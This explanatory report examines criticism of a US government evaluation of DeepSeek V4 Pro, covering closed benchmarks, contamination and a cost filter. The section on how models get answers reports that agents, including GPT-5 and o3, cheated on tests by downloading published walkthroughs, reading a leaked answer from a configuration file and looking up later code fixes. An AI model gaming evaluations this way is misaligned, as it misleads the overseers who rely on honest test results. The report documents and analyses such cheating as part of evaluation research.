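# Criticism of the US government's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro: non-public benchmarks and the cost filter

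## What did CAISI test, and what did it conclude?

On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, and that it cost less to use than an American model of about the same ability. Critics objected that some of the tests behind the capability finding were closed to outsiders, who could not check the results. They also objected that the cost finding was based on a comparison with only one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, because a filter that CAISI applied beforehand had excluded the others.

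### The evaluator and the model

CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. It makes voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and evaluates models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. According to NIST's page on the centre, its job also includes assessing the AI systems of US adversaries and the state of international competition, and representing US interests against foreign regulation. After evaluating V4 Pro, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

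DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 with a smaller model, V4 Flash, and describes both as preview versions. According to DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output) and uses 49 billion of them for any one piece of text. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run it on their own machines. The parameters are available under the MIT License, a permissive free-software licence, according to DeepSeek's model card (2026).

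DeepSeek also sells access to V4 Pro running on its own servers and charges by the token, a short stretch of text that is often a word or part of one. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the user sends), a lower rate for input that the server has recently processed and kept in a cache, and another rate for output (what the model writes). When CAISI made its comparison, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was cheaper for uncached input, at $0.75, but more expensive for cached input, at $0.075, and for output, at $4.50.

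### The nine benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If the tasks are public, anyone can rerun the test. But public tasks and their answers can also end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without improving its ability. Researchers call this contamination. The owner of a non-public benchmark guards against it by withholding the tasks, but outsiders then cannot inspect them or repeat the test.

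The main results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) come from nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI describes two of them as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. In it, the model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that require inferring a rule from a few examples. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks.

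CAISI also put together the cybersecurity test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, but does not count it as held-out. In a "capture the flag" (CTF) exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. CAISI took 285 difficult CTF challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

The other six benchmarks came from outside CAISI. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. FrontierScience, from OpenAI, combines science olympiad problems with open-ended, PhD-level research tasks, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The three mathematics benchmarks use competition problems. OTIS-AIME-2025 is a mock version of a US qualifying exam, and PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025 come from student contests at Princeton and Stanford.

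CAISI ran its own copy of V4 Pro on cloud-based chips, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reasoning at the maximum level. For tasks that take many steps, it used the standard agent harness in Inspect, an evaluation toolkit. An agent harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task one action at a time. CAISI limited each model to one million weighted tokens of text per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and to 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. To rule out a faulty set-up, it checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That benchmark is a plain question-and-answer test, so the check was useful for the basic installation but could not have caught a problem in the agent harness.

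### The results

The percentages below are shares of tasks solved, except on PortBench, which gives partial credit. The last column marks the benchmarks CAISI used in its cost comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Used for cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (imputed) | Yes |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% | Yes |
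| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% | No |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% | Yes |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% | Yes |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | no score | 63% | 46% | No |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% | Yes |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% | Yes |
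| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% | Yes |
| All five | Capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | No |

OpenAI makes GPT-5.5 and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic makes Opus 4.6. All ran at their highest reasoning settings.

V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate, because CAISI had results for only a subset of the test and inferred the full score from them statistically. The largest gap in the table, 39 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, therefore depends on that estimate. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because its run had technical problems. CAISI also warns that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it used different prompts, a different harness and different token budgets. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged over tasks, while the ARC Prize Foundation computes its official scores differently.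 The SWE-Bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2 rows therefore don't exactly match figures published elsewhere.

CAISI updated the page on 2 May, a day after releasing it, without saying what had changed. A Hacker News user, ollin, had already copied the table into a thread there. The scores in that copy all match the current ones. It has the asterisk for the note on SWE-Bench Verified, but not the marks for the notes on ARC-AGI-2 averaging and the imputed cyber score. CAISI probably added those two notes in the update. ollin may instead have dropped their marks in copying, though it would be a little odd to lose only those two.

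### The capability verdict

The bottom row of the table shows what CAISI calls "IRT-estimated Elo", a single capability score that it derives from which models solved which tasks. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by about ten.

V4 Pro scores 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times lower. Under CAISI's statistical model, if V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% and GPT-5.4 mini about 43%. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini overlap, but V4 Pro is ahead on six of the eight benchmarks run on both models and level on the other two.

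CAISI concluded from these scores that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The table has no column for GPT-5, so readers cannot check the comparison there. CAISI's chart of capability over time, which uses a larger pool of 35 models and 16 benchmarks, also shows the American frontier about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months, based on standard reasoning benchmarks.

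CAISI also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The model scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics sets and within seven on SWE-Bench Verified and the two science tests. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, but only by one to five points. It finished 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall because it trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the same three tests. Two of the three are the tests that CAISI calls held-out, and CAISI assembled the third, which is why the choice of benchmarks became disputed.

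CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its scoring method. ABC News (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The cost verdict

CAISI found V4 Pro more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability. It based this on a comparison with one model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that passed a filter for performance on public benchmarks and price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

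These figures measure the cost of finishing a task, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token. Suppose, leaving input aside, that GPT-5.4 mini writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem. At OpenAI's price, that costs 4.5 cents. V4 Pro would cost about 3.5 cents for the same number of tokens, but about 4.9 cents if it needed 14,000. A model with a lower output price can therefore cost more on a particular benchmark if it uses enough extra tokens. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved correctly, which prevents a model from appearing cheap because it gave up early but also leaves out the cost of each model's failures. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself but used the developers' listed prices, so the dollar amounts are what a customer would have paid for access at those rates, not what a company would pay to run the downloaded model on its own hardware.

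CAISI's findings favor the United States on capability and China on cost. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026), an early press account, took its headline from the capability finding but also credited DeepSeek with "a clear edge" on price.

### Which tests fed which verdict

All nine benchmarks in the table measure capability, but CAISI included only seven in its cost comparison. It left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two it calls held-out. CAISI said its cost comparison method could not yet handle PortBench's continuous partial credit, and the failed GPT-5.4 mini run on ARC-AGI-2 left nothing to compare with. Any flaws in those two tests therefore could not have affected the count of five out of seven or the range from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

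The filter also doesn't affect the eight-month figure. CAISI used it to choose which American model to compare with V4 Pro on cost, not to decide which models or tasks went into the capability score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both have capability scores even though neither passed the filter. If CAISI had chosen a different American model for the cost comparison, or several, V4 Pro would still have scored 800.

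The two are connected in one way. After picking GPT-5.4 mini on public benchmarks and price, CAISI cited the capability scores of 749 and 800 as a sign that it and V4 Pro were of similar ability. V4 Pro's score draws on the held-out tests, so a critic who distrusts those tests can fairly set that evidence aside. The public benchmarks in the table still put the two models close together, with V4 Pro one point ahead on SWE-Bench Verified, level on FrontierScience and three to seven points ahead on the rest.

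## Who called the method "convenient", and what did they object to?

The charge that CAISI's method was "convenient" comes from press coverage in the first week of May 2026, which attributed it to unnamed critics. Researchers and developers who criticised the evaluation under a name or a consistent pseudonym had narrower complaints, mostly about the capability verdict. Some of them still thought American models were well ahead.

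### Where the word came from

Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, reported in a headline that experts were "not sure" about the government's finding, but the English text of the article names no expert. The writer quoted only one critic, the pseudonymous developer Ex0byt, who had posted on X that there was no gap and that nobody was eight months behind. The rest of the quotation is a complaint about American companies and their closed releases. Ex0byt did not discuss CAISI's tests, scoring or cost comparison.

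The word "convenient" appears in a Russian version dated 5 May, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* ("The US government claims that the best Chinese AI models lag behind American ones", 2026). According to the summary under the headline, critics call the methodology convenient, but no such critic appears in the body. The only candidates there are Ex0byt, whose name the site spells Ex0bit, and unnamed users who read the methodology and began asking questions.

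No English original of that standfirst has turned up. The closest match is a three-sentence English summary, onpagenews' *US Government Evaluates AI Models* (2026), dated a day before the Russian text. It has the same points in the same order: experts have doubts, GPT-5.4 mini is the exception among American models, and critics call the evaluation convenient. Both texts probably go back to an English standfirst that once appeared above Decrypt's article, but this is an inference, since onpagenews lists no source. A writer at Digit, an Indian technology site, also called the method convenient, but was giving a personal opinion rather than reporting someone else's.

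The two surviving summaries disagree on what was convenient. According to the Russian one, V4 Pro lost to every American model except GPT-5.4 mini, which is true of the capability scores for the three American models in CAISI's table. According to the English one, CAISI excluded every American model except GPT-5.4 mini, which is true only of the cost comparison.

### The "hit piece" was about an earlier evaluation

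Some coverage also linked an older dispute to V4 Pro. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a news summary for developers, reported that sceptics were pointing to a top-voted Hacker News thread that called NIST's evaluation a "hit piece". According to Doolpa, the thread's argument was that held-out tests such as PortBench are biased against open-weight models, whose developers cannot prepare for them.

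The phrase comes from Eric Hartford's essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which is about a report that NIST published on 30 September 2025, seven months before the V4 Pro evaluation. Hartford, who makes uncensored language models, does not mention PortBench. The 2025 report covered older DeepSeek models and reached a harsher verdict. NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) that DeepSeek lagged American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. By May 2026, CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion on cost.

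Much of the essay also doesn't apply to V4 Pro because Hartford mainly objected to NIST's security warnings, and CAISI's V4 Pro report tests the model's hacking ability but not whether it is safe to deploy. Hartford argued that NIST had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the downloaded model locally, which sends nothing.

Two of Hartford's complaints came up again in 2026. One was that CAISI had used private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce or verify. The other was that it had left out relevant competitors, which for Hartford meant open models such as Llama and Mistral, although the 2025 report did include an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hartford also wrote that NIST had "conveniently" not tested older American models for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's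 safety training. DeepSeek's defenders were therefore already using the word, though there is no evidence that Decrypt took it from them.

CAISI said it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance. Doolpa also presented this statement as a reply to the thread, but CAISI made it in the evaluation itself, beside its comparison with DeepSeek's own results.

### Closed tests and an American advantage

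Critics of the non-public benchmarks often failed to separate the claim that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's results from the claim that the tests favour American models. Whether a test is public does not determine whether it is fair. If only the first claim is true, the eight-month figure is unverified but may well be right, whereas it is too high if the tests favour American models.

takoekino.pro made the first claim in its broadest form: nobody can reproduce CAISI's results, because two of the nine benchmarks are closed and the gap is largest on those two. This goes too far. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks and compare their scores with CAISI's. They can't recompute the overall capability score without the tasks that CAISI and the ARC Prize Foundation withhold. The site also took its example of a closed test from CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is not one of the two that CAISI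 describes as held-out.

The second claim was clearest in a Hacker News thread started by enraged_camel, which had two points and six comments. There ollin, who copied CAISI's table into the discussion, offered two readings of it. The charitable one, which ollin leaned towards, is that DeepSeek has tuned its model well for public benchmarks, but the model is less generally intelligent than GPT-5.5 on tasks it has not seen. The less charitable one is that the US government has found that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run.

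Under either reading, we would expect a wide gap on the closed tests and a narrow gap on the public ones, so the pattern in the table doesn't show which is right. A closed test that CAISI does not control would help. The table includes one, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on it by about as much as on PortBench. ollin's remark about tests that only the government can run does not apply to ARC-AGI-2.

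ollin also suggested a way in which a result could tilt without anyone choosing unfair tasks. Tests of AI agents have many moving parts and break easily. If an evaluator hunts down the faults that hold back one country's models and overlooks those that hold back another's, the scores will drift apart. For that reason ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion. But ollin did not point to any such fault in CAISI's runs. The Decoder raised the question of motive more directly and thought that CAISI probably had a political agenda of its own.

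The most technical criticism came from Florian Brand, who writes about open models for Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter. In a passage mostly written by Brand, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traced the large difference in capability scores to three tests. Brand had a reservation about each: V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond was extrapolated, PortBench is secret, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 in a different way.

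Secrecy is only one of these three reservations. Brand also worried that a few tests with wide gaps can dominate a single combined score and make the overall difference look larger than it is. Finally, Brand thought CAISI's plain agent harness kept models from showing their full ability, and wanted every model, American or Chinese, tested with the harness and prompts that suit it best. Brand did not accuse CAISI of favouring American models.

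Alexander Doria, the pseudonym of the French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, reportedly took a position between the camps, saying that benchmarks both understate and overstate the gap. They can understate it when a developer trains towards familiar public tests, which makes its model look closer to the frontier than it is, and overstate it when an unfamiliar harness makes the same model look further away.

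### The missing Chinese models

In the same Hacker News thread, the user ilia-a doubted the eight-month figure because CAISI seemed to have missed two other Chinese models, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, reportedly named the same two. V4 Pro is the only Chinese model in CAISI's results table.

CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which would be true even if an untested model were better. Some of the coverage dropped that qualification. Doolpa, for example, called V4 Pro the most capable model ever to come from a Chinese lab. But CAISI also described its chart of the eight-month gap as a comparison of the most capable publicly released models from each country. If an untested Chinese model was better than V4 Pro, the Chinese frontier was higher than the chart shows, and the lag was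 shorter.

V4 Pro may have had close rivals. Brand and Lambert called Kimi K2.6 one of the best open models available, and judged Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro to be on par with K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in benchmarks and everyday use. They also reported that other users found V4 Pro underwhelming for its size and were more pleasantly surprised by the much smaller V4 Flash.

CAISI did include at least one of V4 Pro's Chinese competitors. The South Korean news site Digital Today, drawing on a report by the Japanese site Gigazine, noted that V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6, in CAISI's assessment. K2.6 would therefore have needed to improve on K2.5 by more than 200 points to overtake V4 Pro, and by about 660 to catch GPT-5.5. Within one model generation, a gain of just over 200 points is possible, but one of 660 is very unlikely. Leaving out K2.6 could have made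 the lag look somewhat too long, but it hardly created the lag.

The timing also offers an innocent explanation. K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were new when CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April, and Brand and Lambert covered all three in the same monthly round-up. In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1.

Missing models affect a second claim, that China is falling further behind. The claim appeared in the title of enraged_camel's thread, and the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* (2026) that the government's research had found the gap to be widening. In its report, CAISI puts the American lead at "roughly 8 months" but does not say whether it is growing.

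Readers concluded that the gap was widening from the chart, in which CAISI fitted a trend line to each country's leading models. The slope of each line depends on which models are included, and the latest ones can affect it considerably. Adding a stronger Chinese model in April 2026 would have raised the end of the Chinese line and narrowed the apparent gap. Lambert reportedly questioned the chart on this ground, asking which trend line was representative. Shortly before V4 Pro came out, Lambert (2026) had already warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that describing the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have.

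### One American model in the cost comparison

The complaint about the cost filter came from the press. Brand did not raise it in the passage on CAISI's evaluation, and neither did ollin. Several other commenters in enraged_camel's thread made a different point about cost. One wrote that not everyone needs the best model and that price was becoming more important, and another expected Chinese models to stay cheaper because of lower energy costs. CAISI's cost finding supports the view that V4 Pro is good value, though the thread's title mentioned only the capability finding.

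Press coverage mixed the objection with the eight-month figure. The site takoekino.pro wrote that the filter had reduced the whole American frontier to one model. In notes below the article, it said CAISI had contradicted itself by comparing China's flagship with one of the weakest American models and then declaring that China was behind.

CAISI applied the cost filter only "for the purpose of cost comparison". The method would be convenient if CAISI had used it as the site described, but the capability scores rule that out. V4 Pro scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, so an evaluator who compared only those two would have reported a small Chinese lead.

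Without the confusion, a narrower criticism of the cost verdict is still fair. CAISI wrote that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than "other models of similar capability", but compared it with only one. This is a poor basis for calling the evaluation convenient for the United States, though, because the verdict favours DeepSeek.

### People who thought the gap was real, or larger

Brand and co-author Lambert disagreed about the size of the gap between open and closed models. They wrote that Brand believes the best open models are closer to closed ones in real performance, while Lambert, who also considers the benchmarks imperfect, thinks the closed models are further ahead. Someone could therefore criticise CAISI's tests without sharing Ex0byt's view that there was no gap.

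Others had reached similar conclusions without relying on CAISI. Before CAISI's evaluation was published, *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reported DeepSeek's own estimate of a three-to-six-month gap and added that the gap felt larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the best open models eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on private benchmarks and found that public benchmarks significantly understate the gap, though it noted that some of its "private" tests were not fully private. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI use at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reportedly also regarded the gap as real.

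Not everyone in the Hacker News thread sided with DeepSeek. The commenter tokkkie said Chinese models were strong in Japanese because of the shared characters, but guessed that outside language tasks they were at best on the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about seven months before V4 Pro.

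## Which tests were closed to outsiders, and was there good reason?

Two of the nine benchmarks were closed to outsiders. CAISI built one, PortBench, and the other, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. CTF-Archive-Diamond, which press accounts sometimes added to the list, takes its challenges from a public archive. CAISI had a good reason to keep tasks secret, because models do better on tests whose answers they have seen, and it had caught several models looking answers up. It had much less reason to publish so little about PortBench.

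### PortBench

In PortBench, the model gets the source code of a command-line tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language so that it behaves the same way. CAISI has not named the tools or the languages, but a task might involve translating a file-comparison program from Python to Rust.

In May, CAISI described the benchmark in one sentence and promised more detail. It first explained the scoring in July, in the appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI runs the model's program on hidden test cases and reports the "maximum percentage" that it passes. A program that handles 60 cases out of 100 scores 60%, but would score zero on a pass-or-fail test. Hiding the cases stops a model from writing a program that works only on the inputs used for grading.

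CAISI did not explain the word "maximum". It could mean the best of several attempts at a task, or the best version the model produced during one attempt. The first would help a model with erratic results more than a steady one.

CAISI also hasn't said how many tasks PortBench has, but the margins of error in the July report give a rough upper limit. For CTF-Archive-Diamond, they match the ordinary standard error (the amount by which a score would typically vary by chance) for 285 pass-or-fail tasks, so CAISI seems to have used the usual formula. By that formula, V4 Pro's PortBench score of 43.8 ± 5.4 implies at most about 85 tasks, and GLM-5.2's 41.7 ± 4.5 implies at most about 120. PortBench is therefore fairly small, and five faulty tasks could move a score by several points. Still, the 34-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be chance, at more than five times the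 combined standard error.

The promised description does not seem to have appeared. The July report has only the short entry in its appendix, and ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

Outsiders can run a similar test, ProgramBench. A version that bencalvert04 posted in *programbench* has 200 tasks in which the model must rebuild a real open-source command-line tool. The model gets the finished program and its documentation but not the source code, and its score is the share of hidden tests that its version passes. Results on ProgramBench could not confirm CAISI's figures, since the tasks are different, but if V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.5 there, CAISI's PortBench result would look odd.

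### The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Outsiders can't see the tasks that CAISI used, but they can see what the test is like from other puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation publishes.

CAISI chose to include the test and chose how to average the scores. But the foundation controls the puzzles, so CAISI could not have picked individual ones to suit American models.

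The set is only semi-private, and testing can itself leak the tasks. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an evaluator who tests a model on someone else's servers must send them the full text of each task. Whoever runs the servers could log the tasks, which could then end up in a later model's training data.

CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but it downloaded V4 Pro and ran it on its own servers. Its closed tasks therefore passed through services that host American models and never went to DeepSeek. There is no evidence that anyone kept the tasks or trained on them, but if they did leak through CAISI's testing, American developers were better placed to benefit. This worry is more reasonable than the one Doolpa reported, that held-out tests are unfair to open-weight models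 because their developers can't prepare for them. Held-out tests are meant to keep all developers from preparing, whether their models are open or closed.

By July, CAISI's results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI gave no reason for the change. It based GLM-5.2's overall capability score on 15 benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-2 is not among the 15 described in the appendix. PortBench was then the only fully closed test in the overall score, so there was no fully closed test from another organisation to compare it with. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, also had some private tasks.

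### CTF-Archive-Diamond

CAISI's hacking test comes from an archive at Arizona State University. Capture-the-flag competitions usually last a day or two, and the organisers often take the challenges offline afterwards. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the archive collects old challenges and sets them up so that students can attempt them in a web browser. By December 2025 it had more than 650 challenges from over a decade of competitions, and anyone could look at the challenge files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

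pwn.college's *CSAW Quals CTF 2024* gives a sense of what the archive contains. One challenge from that competition invites the player to a game of mini golf in which the hole keeps moving. The competition was meant for beginners, so the challenge may well not be among the 285 difficult ones that CAISI selected.

Decrypt treated CTF-Archive-Diamond as non-public, an easy mistake given CAISI's wording in May. CAISI wrote that its evaluations included non-public benchmarks, and it named CTF-Archive-Diamond alongside PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as a test on which V4 Pro did worse. But it described only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as "non-public", and in July it called CTF-Archive-Diamond "public".

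That description fits the challenges better than the benchmark. CAISI did not list the 285 challenges in either report, link to a list or explain how it measured difficulty, so it is unclear whether an outsider could have downloaded the exact selection in May. Anyone could have downloaded the whole archive and run V4 Pro on it. To reconstruct CAISI's version, they would also have needed to know when CAISI copied the archive, because it keeps growing. pwn.college's *CTF Archive* now includes challenges from more than a dozen competitions held in 2026.

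Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for V4 Pro's result on this test, because many of the challenges had been online for years when DeepSeek trained the model. Its estimated score was still 39 points below GPT-5.5's, a wider gap than on either closed test.

### How models get hold of the answers

Contamination can happen during training or during the test. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include a public benchmark's tasks and answers, as well as solutions that people have discussed on forums or copied into other datasets. A developer can train on this material without meaning to. It can also train on a benchmark deliberately, or write practice tasks that closely resemble it, and outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened.

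During a test, an AI agent with internet access can search for the answer. Answers can also be in the files the evaluator gives the agent. Either can happen even if the benchmark came out after the model, which therefore couldn't have been trained on it.

In November 2025, CAISI described several cases of cheating in its own tests. It had used language models to search the logs of past runs, and staff then checked the successful cases by hand. The clearest examples came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Many have walkthroughs online, written after the original competitions. GPT-5 downloaded one, searched the text for a string in the format of the hidden flag and submitted what it found. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. CAISI had also accidentally left the answer to one Cybench challenge in a configuration file, where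 agents found it.

On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses bugs that programmers fixed long ago, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software to see the fix. Anthropic's Opus 4 searched a project's history and found later changes, but not the fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI found no DeepSeek model using an online solution on Cybench or newer code on SWE-Bench Verified, but warned that its search could have missed some cases.

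Two tasks out of 498 on SWE-Bench Verified are worth only 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5.5 would have had to look up about 110 answers to explain its whole lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI also changed its rules after the review. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests would run fully offline, while hacking tests would allow only software installation and a list of approved sites. If CAISI followed these rules in April 2026, models could not have fetched walkthroughs during CTF-Archive-Diamond, though they could still have remembered some from training.

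CAISI changed its hacking tests at around the same time. Its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, used Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking, and its results table did not include PortBench or ARC-AGI-2 (CAISI, 2025). By April, CTF-Archive-Diamond had replaced both hacking tests in the results table. It has about seven times as many tasks as Cybench, which makes the scores more precise, but it also consists of old competition challenges, so it is just as vulnerable to published solutions. PortBench addressed this problem more fully, at least for software engineering.

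### Do scores fall on unseen tasks?

The best way to measure contamination from training is to give a model two sets of tasks of the same kind and difficulty, one old and public and the other new. If the model does much worse on the new set, it had probably seen the old one. Truong and colleagues cite an example from 2023, when Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. This is strong evidence of contamination in GPT-4, but a test of one old model on twenty problems doesn't show whether Chinese developers' models are more contaminated than American ones.

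The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that open models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. But the public and private benchmarks were different tests, so some of that difference may come from what they measure.

CAISI's figures allow a similar comparison within software engineering, between SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench. The table combines scores from the May and July reports. CAISI published scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini only as whole numbers.

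| Model | Developer | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (closed) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |

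The two Chinese models and GPT-5.4 mini all scored much lower on the closed test than on the public one, and by similar margins. We would expect the Chinese models to drop if their developers had trained them towards public tests. But GPT-5.4 mini was within a point of V4 Pro on the public test and within three points on the closed one, so whatever lowered V4 Pro's score affected an American model of similar ability about equally. Opus 4.8 lost 26 points, even though it had the second-highest score on the public test.

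GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop, losing almost nothing. OpenAI also made one of the models that dropped most, so the results don't divide neatly by developer or country. PortBench may be harder than SWE-Bench Verified, in which case weaker models would fall further even without contamination. GPT-5.5 may also be very good at translating code. The two benchmarks test different skills, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. It does count against the idea that PortBench penalises Chinese or open-weight models as such.

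The case for closed tests doesn't depend on showing that DeepSeek trained on public ones. Evaluators can't see any developer's training data, so with a public test they must either trust the developer's word that the model wasn't trained on it or run expensive checks that may be inconclusive. Using a test that no developer has seen avoids this problem.

Secrecy also affects how developers behave. Truong and colleagues review economic research on how people act when they know exactly how they will be judged. A developer that knows which tests count, and by how much, can concentrate on those tests, while one that doesn't know is safer improving the model overall. Most of the research they discuss favours keeping something hidden. But the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and openness can be better if developers respond to a known test by making their models more capable in general.

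### What outsiders lose

Benchmarks contain plenty of mistakes, and outsiders can't look for them in a closed test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Johns Hopkins and other universities, shows how people find such mistakes. The researchers used the answers of 66 models to 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, to check whether the models that did well overall also did better on each question, as they should on most good questions. On some questions the stronger models did no better, or did worse, which can mean that a question is ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct.

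They found a subtler problem, invisible in the total scores, in a set of 1,000 simple logic puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles were supposed to test deduction, but models' results fell into three groups that mostly matched the animal in the correct answer. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name.

PortBench could have faults of either kind. A hidden test case might require the exact wording of an error message that the original program rarely produces, or a tool might depend on a library with no equivalent in the new language. Faults like these would lower every model's score. The choice of programming languages matters more for a comparison between countries, because a developer that trained its model heavily on one language would gain from a test that used it often. There is no evidence that CAISI chose languages to suit American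 models, but outsiders cannot check.

CAISI itself has benefited from other people's openness. It had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it realised this only by reading the transcripts they had posted, which are full records of what a model did during a test. Users of the same benchmark discovered that models could find solutions in a project's saved history. The benchmark's maintainers had published the logs of earlier submissions, so people could check how much this had affected the rankings.

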